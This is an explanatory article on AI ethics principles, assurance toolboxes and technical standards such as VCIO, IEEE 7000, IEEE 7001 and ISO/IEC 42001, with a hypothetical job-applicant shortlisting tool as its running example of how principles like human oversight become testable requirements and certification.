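# Technical standards for AI and toolboxes for checking ethical principles from design to deployment

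## What are AI standards and assurance toolboxes, and why do ethical principles need them?

An AI standard is a document that members of a recognised body have agreed on, giving requirements, methods or vocabulary for people who build, sell, buy or inspect AI systems. An assurance toolbox is a set of questionnaires, procedures, tests or software for checking an AI application against such requirements, or directly against ethical principles such as fairness and human oversight. AI Verify, a testing toolkit from Singapore, is one example. Assurance is the wider activity of measuring, evaluating and communicating evidence that a system deserves people's trust.

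An ethical principle is a general statement of what an AI system should respect, without a test for whether it does. A requirement is an obligation precise enough that someone can check whether a system meets it. By the end of the 2010s, there were many principles for AI but very few requirements. Standards and toolboxes are the main attempts to turn principles into requirements.

### Where the principles came from

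*From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 70 documents recommending principles for AI appeared in three years. Google, IBM, Microsoft, Intel, a UK House of Lords committee and several research institutes each had one. Part of the reason was a real need for guidance, but Morley and colleagues also thought each party wanted to shape the discussion around its own priorities.

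The best-known lists of ethical principles for AI come from the European Union, the OECD and UNESCO. The European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people. According to CSER, a Cambridge research centre whose co-founder was a member, they came from technology companies, NGOs and academia. Their draft drew more than 500 comments, and the final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, appeared in April 2019. It contains seven "requirements", but they are closer to principles, and none defines what counts as passing.

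Six weeks later, ministers of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). More than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities had worked on it over four meetings. G20 leaders welcomed a version of its five principles that June, and the OECD now counts 47 adherents to the Recommendation. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) has the widest backing, since UNESCO counts all 193 member states as having adopted it. It has four broad values and, beneath them, ten principles. None of the three texts is legally binding.

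| Theme | OECD | EU guidelines | UNESCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness | Part of "human rights and democratic values" | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness and non-discrimination |
| Privacy | Part of the same principle | Privacy and data governance | Right to privacy, and data protection |
| Human control | A safeguard under the same principle | Human agency and oversight | Human oversight and determination |
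| Openness | Transparency and explainability | Transparency | Transparency and explainability |
| Safety | Robustness, security and safety | Technical robustness and safety | Safety and security; proportionality and do no harm |
| Responsibility | Accountability | Accountability | Responsibility and accountability |
| Wider society | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability |
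| No direct counterpart | | | Awareness and literacy; multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance |

The resemblance extends beyond these three. Morley and colleagues cite a review of 84 documents. No principle appeared in all of them, but transparency, justice and fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half. Three days after the OECD published its principles, a Beijing institute backed by the Chinese government published fifteen that were much the same. Still, Morley and colleagues call the consensus fragile, because the wording differs from list to list and nothing stops a country or company from switching to a more convenient list.

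### A running example: shortlisting job applicants

In a hypothetical example, a software company (the provider) sells a large employer (the deployer) a tool that ranks job applications. The employer receives 400 applications for a typical post. The tool reads each CV and application form and scores the applicant based on patterns in the employer's past hiring decisions. It passes the top 40 applications to a recruiter, and nobody reads the other 360.

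Nearly every row of the table applies to this tool. Fairness is at issue because, if past recruiters favoured men, a model trained on their decisions may go on doing so. Human oversight is close to nominal for all but the 40 applications that reach the recruiter. On transparency, the OECD text covers telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, including at work, and giving anyone the system harms enough information to challenge its output. The UNESCO text also includes the option of putting one's case to a staff member who can review and correct the decision. Accountability is hard to assign because the provider can blame the employer's old hiring data, while the employer can blame the provider's model.

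The principles can also conflict with each other. Checking whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic minority requires knowing which applicants belong to it, but a strict reading of privacy would rule out recording that information. UNESCO's member states acknowledged such tensions in their text and left them to a "contextual assessment" in each case. That is sensible advice, but it gives the provider's engineers little guidance on how to resolve the conflict.

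### The objection that principles alone do little

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) is the best-known statement of the problem. AI ethics had settled on principles much like the four of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice), and the resemblance made them more credible. Mittelstadt replied that principles work in medicine because of the practices and institutions that support them, which AI development lacks.

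Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a legal duty of loyalty. The engineers behind the shortlisting tool answer to an employer and to shareholders, not to the applicant. Medicine also has a long record of professional norms, which doctors and legislators have revised after scandals, whereas AI developers come from many disciplines and have no shared account of what a good developer does. Hospitals have ethics committees, licensing boards and case precedents that turn broad principles into daily practice. A negligent doctor can lose the right to work, while a software engineer expelled from a professional association can keep working.

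Mittelstadt's other argument is that "fairness" and "dignity" are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts, which people can sincerely and rationally interpret in conflicting ways. The conflict only becomes apparent when someone has to build something. Two governments can both endorse fairness and disagree completely about whether the shortlisting tool is fair. Agreement on a principle therefore does not guarantee agreement on the more detailed rules that people derive from it, and each step from principle to rule needs its own justification. This applies to standards as much as to company policies, since a committee that sets a numerical limit for bias cannot justify the number by pointing out that 193 states endorsed non-discrimination.

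Some evidence supported the pessimism. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the code of ethics of the ACM, a large computing association, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis which found that codes of conduct reduced unethical behaviour only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

Parts of the argument are out of date because the EU has since passed its AI Act. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists employment among the uses that the Act classes as high-risk and subjects to strict obligations. Providers of hiring software in Europe therefore face a kind of legal accountability that hardly existed in 2019. The point about contested concepts still holds, because someone still has to turn a legal requirement for fairness into something an engineer can check.

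The lists are still useful. Morley and colleagues regard them as a shared foundation that makes it easier for people from different fields to design systems together. The OECD text also recommends that governments promote global technical standards for trustworthy AI, so the OECD evidently expected more work to follow.

### What tools already existed

Morley and colleagues wanted to know how much help developers could already find. They made a grid of five principles (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability) and seven stages of development, from the business case to monitoring. They then searched academic databases and the web, reviewed 425 sources, and placed the tools they found in the grid's 35 boxes.

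Some rows of the grid had many tools. A developer concerned with non-maleficence, the avoidance of harm, could start with a privacy impact assessment at the design phase, use software to remove unneeded data before training, train the model to resist malicious inputs, and finish with a privacy audit of the running system. But the tools were unevenly spread, with the largest cluster under explicability at the testing stage. Many of these were statistical methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. Morley and colleagues suspected that explanation attracted so much work because it looks mathematically tractable, and they doubted that the results were much use to the people affected. In their example, a lender rejects a mortgage application because of the applicant's gender, but explains only that a higher income would have changed the outcome.

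The column for deployment was nearly empty. Few tools helped a developer assess what a live system did to individuals, and fewer still dealt with its effects on society. Most of the tools were also hard to use because they had little documentation and required a high level of skill. The search left out tools for single industries and missed the private toolkits of consulting firms, so more tools existed than the grid shows. Morley and colleagues also warned against treating the boxes as a checklist.

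A larger review six years later found a similar pattern. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sorted 226 tools by the stage they address and the people whose responsibilities they cover. Only 82 came with any evidence that their makers had checked whether they were usable or effective, and even a hypothetical case study counted as evidence. Of those 82, about 60% addressed statistical modelling, 23% deployment and 17% the early decision about whether an AI system is worth having. While 78% covered developers, under 10% covered affected communities. For the shortlisting tool, the people who train the model would have plenty of help and the applicants very little.

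Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025), in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, reviewed the 106 tools on the Morley grid, dropped those no longer available, and built a simpler guide for developers. They sent a survey to 40 self-driving car companies. Only nine people answered, too few to draw firm conclusions from, but they made the familiar comments that the language was still too high-level and that they wanted precise instructions and examples.

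### What a technical standard adds

Anyone can publish a toolbox, but a technical standard needs a committee's approval. The AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* uses "standard" only for voluntary documents that standards development organisations produce by consensus among interested parties. A customer can still require a standard in a contract, and in the EU a harmonised standard (one written at the Commission's request to support a law) can become the usual way to comply with that law.

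Four kinds matter for AI, and they answer different questions about the shortlisting tool.

- A vocabulary standard fixes terms, so that the provider and the employer mean the same thing by "model" or "training data". ISO/IEC 23053, which OIML's *International Standards on AI* describes as a common vocabulary and model for machine-learning systems, is of this kind.
- A management-system standard concerns how an organisation governs its work: who is responsible, how it handles risks, how it corrects mistakes. ISO/IEC 42001 is the main one for AI. A provider could meet it in full and still sell a poor ranking tool.
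- A process standard lays down the steps of a particular task. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the example of ISO/IEC 42005, with its eight-step method for assessing a system's impact on people.
- A test-method standard specifies how to measure something, so that two laboratories get comparable results. ISO/IEC TS 4213, for instance, covers the performance of machine-learning classifiers, systems that sort cases into categories. Knowing how to measure a property does not tell anyone what result is good enough, and the threshold, the value at which a system passes or fails, may have to come from somewhere else.

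A handful of organisations produce most of these documents. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national member bodies and publish their AI standards jointly. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has its own standards programme, which includes a standard on measurable levels of transparency. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards committees, are writing the standards that support the AI Act. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency that publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It also champions an "industry-led, market-driven, and voluntary approach" to international standards (NIST, 2026).

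### When the checking happens, and what it establishes

Morley and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into seven stages and Kuehnert and colleagues into nine, but three are enough for most purposes. Design covers the decision to build or buy a system, its intended purpose and its requirements. Development covers collecting data, training the model and testing it, up to release. Deployment begins when the system goes into use and includes monitoring, updates and eventual retirement. Real projects return to earlier stages. For example, an employer that sees odd shortlists of candidates after deployment may ask the provider to go back to the training data.

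Verification means confirming with evidence that a system meets its specified requirements, while validation means confirming that those requirements are adequate for the system's intended purpose. Suppose the shortlisting tool is required to match the choices of the employer's past recruiters nine times out of ten. A test on old applications that were not used to develop the model can verify this. But if the recruiters were bad judges of who would do the job well, a tool that matches their choices would pass verification but fail validation.

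People in the field use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Kuehnert and colleagues use "testing" for checks that a system works as expected, and "validation" for checks that its accuracy and fairness reach the level needed for release. Machine-learning engineers also use "validation data" to mean a sample for comparing and tuning models. When a provider says its tool "has been validated", it could therefore mean several things, and a buyer should ask which.

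### Who does the checking

The provider can check its own tool, which is called self-assessment. The EU expert group's guidelines led to a checklist for this, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020. People inside the company have the best access to the data and the code, but they also have the strongest incentive to judge the tool favorably.

A customer audit is a check by the buyer. Before signing a contract, the employer might ask for test results, question the provider's engineers, or run the tool on last year's applications and compare the shortlists. The employer wants to avoid a discrimination claim, but it also wants to fill posts cheaply, and still no one represents the rejected applicants in the audit.

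A third-party audit brings in a body with no stake in the sale. It may end in certification, which the Schwartz Reisman Institute (2023) defines as an independent body's attestation that an organisation, its staff, its systems or its products meet objective standards, often with a mark or label. Certifiers also have to be checked, which is called accreditation. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. A management system certificate is evidence about how the provider runs its AI work, so an employer who wants to know whether the tool ranks women fairly will also need a test of the tool.

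## How does an ethical principle become a requirement that can be tested?

To test the shortlisting tool for human oversight, someone first has to decide what would count as failing. One employer could claim oversight because a recruiter reads the top 40 applications, while another might think a person should look at all 400. Three published methods turn a principle into something an assessor can check. The VCIO model starts from a fixed list of values and ends in a graded label. IEEE 7000 starts from a particular system and the people it will affect. IEEE 7001 covers only transparency, which it divides into levels.

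### The VCIO model

VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) applied the VCIO model to AI. VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, led the group.

A value is a general concern, such as transparency. A criterion states what would fulfil or violate that value. Assessors can rarely observe a criterion directly, so they look for an indicator, a sign of whether it is met. Observables are the graded levels at which they may find that indicator. In one of the group's examples, a criterion for transparency is that developers disclose where their data came from. The indicator is whether they documented the data's origin, and the observables range from full logging with version control to no logging.

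Like Mittelstadt, the group holds that nobody can simply deduce a lower level from the one above it. People who drink from a lake and people who fish in it both want good water quality, but the drinkers want less phosphate than is best for the fish. A chemist can measure the phosphate precisely without settling what the level ought to be. Choosing an indicator is therefore as much a value judgement as choosing a value. The group uses a borrowed phrase, "indicator politics", to describe this.

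In April 2022 VDE turned the model into a specification, VDE SPEC 90012. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) covers transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. The project group included staff from BASF, Siemens, SAP, several universities and TÜV Süd, a testing company. VDE does not require all interested parties to take part in developing this type of document, and it published no draft beforehand, so the specification has a weaker claim to consensus than a full standard.

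The project group made human oversight one of three criteria under accountability rather than one of the five values. It therefore counts for a third of one of the five grades, although it has its own heading in the EU guidelines.

Each indicator is a question with answers graded from A (fully met) to G (not met at all). One question is what the developer did to stop the system from interfering with the operator's decisions in unintended ways. The developer gets a D for documenting how much control the human has, and a C if the documentation allows an audit. For a B, the interface must let the operator influence the decision. For an A, the operator must be able to understand and influence the decision easily, and there must be a record of both the system's proposal and the human's decision. An assessor can check all of this by reading documents and inspecting the interface, without watching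 anyone at work.

### Combining the observables into a grade

Each letter has a score, from 0 for A to 6 for G. The assessor averages the scores of the indicators under a criterion, rounds the result and converts it back into a letter, then does the same with the criteria under a value. Some indicators, called anchors in the specification, can override the average. A G on a negative anchor gives the criterion a G, and an A on a positive anchor gives it an A. None of the five oversight indicators is an anchor.

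Assessors may also skip indicators that do not apply, so the shortlisting tool's rating for human oversight can depend on which type of oversight its provider claims. The specification has separate questions for three types: "human in command", where a person makes the final decision from the system's suggestions, "human in the loop", where a person can intervene in every decision, and "human on the loop", where a person monitors the system's operation. Suppose the provider says that a recruiter has the final word. It then answers only the two questions for human in command and skips the one about recording the human's decision, which applies only to human in the loop. It has documented the expertise that a recruiter needs (an A, or 0), and new users need a guided introduction (a C, or 2). The average is 1, so the tool gets a B for human oversight, even though no one reads most of the applications.

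Averaging the criteria can hide even more. If a product earned a G on oversight and an A on the other two accountability criteria, its scores of 6, 0 and 0 would average 2, and the label would show a C for accountability.

The AI Ethics Impact Group had advised against averaging. It regarded every indicator as necessary, so a good result on one could not make up for a bad result on another. For example, a developer who checks for bias but doesn't correct it has achieved no more than one who never checked. The group preferred to set minimum requirements for each grade, though it conceded that providers would then have little reason to improve any indicator beyond the minimum. How to combine the results is a value judgement, and VDE's project group made a different choice even though it was using the AI Ethics Impact Group's model.

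Hauschke and Hildebrandt leave it to companies, users and governments to set the minimum grade that a hiring tool needs. The AI Ethics Impact Group wanted to set minimum levels by context, using a matrix of how severe the potential harm is and how much the people affected depend on the decision. The matrix has five classes, ranging from uses that need no ethical rating to uses for which the group would allow no automated decision system.

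### IEEE 7000: from stakeholders' values to system requirements

Under IEEE 7000-2021, a project team works out which values matter for its own system. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes the process. It is an insiders' account, since both worked on the standard, Spiekermann as vice-chair.

The team begins with a concept of operations, which describes what the system is for, who will use it and in what setting. For the shortlisting tool, this would cover the recruiters, the 400 applications per post and the cut-off at 40. The team and a broad group of stakeholders then answer three questions, each drawn from a different moral theory.

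- Utilitarianism: which human, social, economic or other values would the system help or harm if people used it at scale?
- Virtue ethics: what would widespread use do in the long run to the character of the people it affects? Recruiters, for instance, might lose the habit of reading closely.
- Duty ethics: which of the team members' own principles does the system touch that they would want society to preserve?

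If the local culture has a distinct ethical tradition, the team can add a fourth question based on it. In three case studies, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average in response to such questions. Students who examined a telemedicine start-up in Vienna listed 54 ways it could violate values and 63 values it promoted.

Spiekermann and Winkler prefer open questions because a ready-made list can narrow people's thinking. They describe two groups of students who studied an app for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. The students who had read a list of principles that included privacy named privacy as the main ethical challenge. The others, who had visited the shop and talked to customers, found that helpfulness mattered most. This is weak evidence against lists, because the visit could also explain the difference.

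The team next groups the answers around core values and notes what each value might mean in practice. For privacy, one stakeholder might want no unauthorised recording and another good data security. Stakeholders seldom think of everything, so the team fills the gaps from law and philosophy.

Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values against seven criteria, including whether the system is good for society, whether the organisation uses people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can accept responsibility for the ranking. They must also consider existing law and ethical guidelines. The retailer would have to rank privacy high enough to comply with data protection law, even if its customers cared more about getting help.

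The team then turns each value into ethical value requirements, which are organisational or technical obligations that serve the value. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020), an earlier paper on the method, introduced the term for the missing link between stakeholders' values and technical design. For informed consent, for example, a requirement might be that the information is "instantly accessible and comprehensible for laypeople". The team can make the requirement more testable by adding a numerical threshold, but it has to choose the number itself.

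Suppose applicants say they want a person to consider what they have written. The requirement might be that a recruiter who knows the job reads each application before the employer rejects it. Part of this is organisational, because the employer needs enough recruiters. For the technical part, the team asks what could defeat the requirement and designs a control against each threat. A recruiter who is short of time might just confirm the software's ranking, so the team could make the software require a written reason for every decision. For high-risk systems, the team also estimates how likely and how damaging each threat is, and documents the risk that remains.

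The team records all of this in a Value Register, a numbered chain that links each system requirement to the value behind it. This traceability, probably the method's clearest benefit, lets an auditor see where a requirement came from or at which step the team dropped a value.

The evidence for the other benefits comes from a few projects, mostly studied by people who developed the method. The chief technology officer of UNICEF's Yoma platform told Spiekermann that the method brought an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system, and said they would use it again. At a telemedicine company that had already settled on its business purpose, managers were less willing to change their plans.

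### IEEE 7001: levels of transparency

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft of what became IEEE 7001-2021. The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of a decision and meaningful to the person who receives it. Different people need different information, so the draft has separate levels for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* lists the same five groups for the final standard, with five levels for each. Winfield and colleagues give these levels from the draft, in a shortened version for robots:

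| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the scene before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
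| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Each level for investigators builds on the one before it, but a designer may offer users level 2 instead of level 1. The assessor determines whether each feature is demonstrably present.

A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so Winfield and colleagues warn that calling a product "compliant" would be misleading without giving its level for each group. They think an ethical risk assessment should determine which level to aim for. In their example of a hospital cleaning robot, the maker chooses level 3 for accident investigators and records that it is not aiming higher because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn.

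The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed product already offered and the higher levels beyond common practice. Some of the higher levels relied on unfinished research.

The choice of groups was also a value judgement, and it matters for the shortlisting tool. The tool's users are the recruiters, so the "why" function is for them, although rejected applicants need it more. The applicants fit best under the general public, whose levels begin with the system identifying itself as a machine and go on to warnings and information about the data it collects.

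### Human oversight of the shortlisting tool, step by step

None of these methods supplies numbers for a hiring tool, so the provider and the employer have to choose their own. Suppose they agree that, for each post, a recruiter will read the top 40 applications and another 20 drawn at random from the remaining 360. The recruiter sees whether the tool recommends each applicant and can overrule it in either direction.

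| Step | What they write down | The value judgement | Who made it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principle | Human oversight | People should be able to check and correct AI systems | The EU's expert group and the governments behind the OECD and UNESCO texts |
| Criterion | Recruiters examine applications themselves and depart from the ranking when they have reason to | Oversight means checking individual decisions, not just monthly statistics | The employer's head of recruitment |
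| Indicators | The share of recommendations that recruiters overrule, and the median time they spend on a file | Disagreement and time count as signs of independent judgement | The provider's product team, which decided what the software logs |
| Thresholds | Recruiters overrule between 5% and 15%, and spend at least three minutes on a file | How much staff time a fair reading is worth | The employer's personnel and finance directors |
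| Evidence | A log of each recommendation, decision, reading time and written reason, with a quarterly check by an internal auditor | Whose word is good enough | The employer's compliance officer |

The acceptable range for how often recruiters overrule the tool could come from a pilot in which two experienced recruiters read 200 old applications without seeing the tool's recommendations and disagreed with it on about 10% of them. Allowing five percentage points either side gives a range of about 5% to 15%. The 10% was measured, but using those two recruiters as the standard and setting the margin at five points were judgements.

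The reading threshold depends on how long reading takes. At three minutes a file, reading 60 files takes three hours per post, while reading all 400 would take 20 hours. The directors settled for three hours, which leaves 340 applications unread. Applicants might have chosen a different criterion, such as a right to have a person reconsider any rejection.

A log of how long each recruiter spends on each file also records staff performance, so better evidence of oversight leaves the recruiters with somewhat less privacy. The employer could report only team medians, but then the auditor could not tell whether one recruiter was skipping files.

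### How an indicator can pass while the principle fails

Suppose the tool makes a wrong recommendation on 6 of the 60 files. An attentive recruiter finds and overrules those 6, a rate of 10%. A bored recruiter reaches the same rate by overruling 6 files at random, typing "better fit" as the reason, and leaving each file open for three minutes while answering email.

On average, only 0.6 of the bored recruiter's 6 choices will correct a mistake (6 × 6/60). The other 5.4 will turn a right recommendation into a wrong one. The post then has 10.8 wrong decisions, compared with 6 if the recruiter had accepted every recommendation. Both recruiters meet both thresholds, but the bored one has made the shortlist worse.

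In measurement theory, this is a problem of construct validity. A construct is something people cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or, in this case, oversight. A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the construct and not something else. *Measurement and Fairness* (Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, 2021) brought the idea into the debate about algorithms and traced many of the harms discussed there to a mismatch between what developers meant to measure and what they measured. Validity is different from reliability, which is whether a measure gives consistent results. The software's timer is very reliable, but it cannot distinguish reading from answering email.

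The theory provides several ways to examine the overrule rate. The first is to check whether the indicators cover the whole construct. Here they do not, because 340 applicants get no human attention. The second is to look for other things that could move the number. A rate of 2% might mean that recruiters approve everything without thinking, or that the tool is rarely wrong. The third is to consider how people behave once they know about the measure. Recruiters below 5% near the end of a quarter may overrule a few files just to get into the band.

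The employer could also check the overrule rate against a second measure of oversight, by planting files with deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many the recruiters catch. A recruiter who overrules 10% of recommendations at random would catch about 10% of the planted errors, while an attentive one should catch most of them. The share they catch is much better evidence of oversight than the overrule rate, though somebody still has to decide which recommendations are wrong.

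IEEE 7001 has a similar weakness because it tests whether a feature is present. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) examines the standard's worked example of a medical diagnosis system, in which clinicians need an interactive explanation of how it works and the ability to ask "why?" and "what if?". The example includes no check of whether an explanation matches the actual reason for the diagnosis. The draft's definition requires information to be honest, but an assessor who only confirms that the "why" function exists has not tested for honesty. This gap matters more than it did in 2021 because AI systems can now produce fluent explanations of almost anything.

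Some newer schemes include checks on what people understand. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (2025) reserves its top level of transparency for systems whose users accurately understand how the system works, and it requires testing with those users. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) breaks transparency into organisational and technical measures, one of which is to evaluate whether the organisation's information produces adequate understanding. Such tests take more work than checking for a feature, and they still need a threshold for "adequate".

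### Why a flawed indicator may still be better than none

A defender of these methods could accept all these criticisms and still want the indicator written down. An employer that promises only "meaningful human oversight" also applies some test, perhaps just that a recruiter clicks a button, but outsiders cannot see or challenge it. Once the employer writes down 5% to 15% and three minutes, applicants can object that most files go unread, a statistician can point out the problem of random overruling, and a judge can ask who chose three minutes and why. Winfield and colleagues make a similar argument for assessing systems that learn, where they see particular value in exposing gaps in transparency.

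This seems right, but only if outsiders can see the indicator and have some way to change it. IEEE (2021) offers IEEE 7001 free of charge, so anyone can at least read the levels. A Value Register doesn't help a rejected applicant if the company keeps it private. The AI Ethics Impact Group wanted all stakeholders to negotiate the minimum requirements for each grade, whereas VDE published its specification without a public draft. In the shortlisting example, the employer and the provider chose everything below the principle, and the applicants had no say.

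## What do the main international and national standards require?

Most international standards on AI come from one ISO and IEC committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. In July 2026, SC 42 had 44 published standards and 48 in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. Many of these documents offer guidance, which companies need not follow. Five of the 13 main drafts on the data sheet have "guidance" in their titles.

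### The work of SC 42

The committee's vocabulary standards include ISO/IEC 22989, which defines the basic terms, and ISO/IEC 12792, which classifies the kinds of information that make an AI system transparent. Another group, on running an organisation, includes ISO/IEC 42001 and guidance on managing AI risks (ISO/IEC 23894), on what AI means for corporate governance (ISO/IEC 38507) and on assessing a system's impact on people (ISO/IEC 42005). *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that a company can be certified to 42001 but not to 23894 or 42005.

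The more technical documents cover data quality (the ISO/IEC 5259 series), the robustness of neural networks (the ISO/IEC 24029 series), and the treatment of unwanted bias (the specification ISO/IEC TS 12791). The provider of the shortlisting tool could use them to decide what to measure and how.

Much of the work in development concerns AI systems in use and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. SC 42 is drafting documents on logging (ISO/IEC 24970), the data an incident report should contain (ISO/IEC 25870), the risks of generative AI (ISO/IEC TS 25568) and AI testing (the ISO/IEC 42119 series). Its draft on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, could help the employer decide what its recruiters should do, but it too is guidance.

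SC 42 has published an overview of AI ethics, ISO/IEC TR 24368, which ISO says does not advocate any single value system. The planned next step, ISO/IEC 22443, covers how an organisation can identify and address societal concerns and ethical considerations during a system's life. ISO registered the draft technical specification for formal approval on 18 May 2026, and Portail Qualité still listed it as in development that July. ISO describes it as guidance that expands on the existing governance, management and impact assessment standards, so even after publication it will probably contain few requirements that an auditor could check a company against.

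### ISO/IEC 42001: requirements for the company

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, contains requirements. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Slovenia published the European edition as SIST's *Information technology* (2026).

The standard has the same structure as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes this structure as a plan-do-check-act cycle that runs through clauses 4 to 10. For the provider of the shortlisting tool, one round of the cycle might go like this:

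- Plan (clauses 4 to 7): The provider decides which of its activities the management system covers and whose expectations it will address. Its top managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The provider writes risk criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, assesses the tool against them, and considers what the tool could do to applicants, including through foreseeable misuse.
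- Do (clause 8): It carries out its plan for dealing with the risks. It repeats the assessments at planned intervals and before significant changes, such as retraining the model on another employer's hiring decisions.
- Check (clause 9): It measures what it has decided to measure, audits itself, and reports the results to top management.
- Act (clause 10): When it finds a failure to meet a requirement, it corrects the failure, looks for the cause, checks whether the same thing could happen elsewhere, and reviews whether the correction worked.

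The provider makes the important choices during planning. It sets the risk criteria, and its objectives have to be measurable only "if practicable". It must document the results of the impact assessment, but it decides whether to show them to applicants or anyone else outside the company.

### The controls in Annex A

A control is a measure that maintains or changes a risk. Annex A lists 38 controls in nine areas. The examples below apply one control from each area to the shortlisting tool.

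| Area | Controls | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data that the tool uses |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess how the tool could affect applicants |
| System life cycle | 9 | Define how to verify and validate the tool, and by what criteria |
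| Data | 5 | Record where the past hiring decisions came from |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Give people a way to report harm from the tool |
| Use | 3 | Make sure that people use the tool only as intended |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities between provider and employer |

Most of these controls lead to process checks, in which an auditor looks at documents to see whether the company followed a procedure. The control on verification and validation comes closest to a technical test, but the company writes the test and the criteria.

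Annex B has more specific advice on each control. Its advice on verification and validation, for example, includes setting acceptable error rates and evaluating whether the people subject to a decision can interpret the system's output. For reporting concerns, it recommends anonymity and protection from reprisals. But a company doesn't have to justify leaving out anything in Annex B, so the provider could meet the control on reporting concerns with a process that employees are afraid to use.

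A company may leave out Annex A controls too, but it has to justify each exclusion in a statement of applicability, which also lists the controls it considers necessary and the reasons for including them. It may argue that its risk assessment shows no need for a control, or that no outside rule requires it. It can also add controls of its own.

The employer can reasonably leave out the control on preparing data if it seeks certification as a user of the tool and never trains a model. It would be more worrying if the provider left out the control on societal impacts, arguing that one employer's shortlists don't affect society. If the provider sells the same tool to 500 employers, all of them may turn down an applicant whom the tool ranks low. An auditor can challenge the provider's argument, but the argument is based on a risk assessment that used the provider's own criteria.

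The clauses in the body of the standard still apply. For instance, a provider that leaves out all four controls on impact assessment must still have a process for assessing how its systems could affect people, because clause 6.1.4 requires one.

### How certification works

Certification is voluntary. A certificate typically lasts three years, with annual surveillance audits, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*. The first audit has two stages. Auditors usually first review the company's documents and readiness, then check whether the company does what the documents describe.

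ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, supplements ISO's general rules for certifying management systems (ISO, 2025). Certifiers may not advise their clients on managing AI or carry out their internal audits, even under another name. Each auditor needs at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, including at least one related to AI, and at least 24 hours of relevant training. Leaders of audit teams need experience of at least three audits under ISO/IEC 42001. For up to two years after the year of publication, they can qualify with three information security audits instead, so some early certificates may come from teams whose leader is new to auditing AI.

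Auditors may also see less than a buyer would expect. Before the audit, the company tells the certifier what it considers too confidential to show, which can include source code and raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If not, the audit has to wait until the company grants access. Otherwise, the company may be certified without the auditors seeing the code or data behind its product.

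Each certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, processes or services. A provider may therefore advertise that it has a certified management system, but it may not put a "42001 certified" label on the shortlisting tool. A product label needs a separate certification scheme, in which the 42001 certificate can be part of the evidence.

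Accredited certification began only in 2024–2025, so there is little experience to judge the system by. *LAAF* (2026), a proposal for making language-model applications accountable, calls the evidence on adoption thin.

### What a certificate proves about the shortlisting tool

Suppose the provider writes in its risk criteria that women's chance of reaching the shortlist must be at least 60% of men's. It tests the tool on 400 old applications, half from women and half from men. The tool shortlists 16 women (8%) and 24 men (12%). Since 8% is two thirds of 12%, the tool passes. A manager accepts the remaining risk and the provider files the result.

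An auditor would find that the company set a criterion, tested against it, and had the designated manager approve the outcome. A competitor whose criterion was 80% could hold the same certificate, even though it would have to treat the same shortlist as an unacceptable risk.

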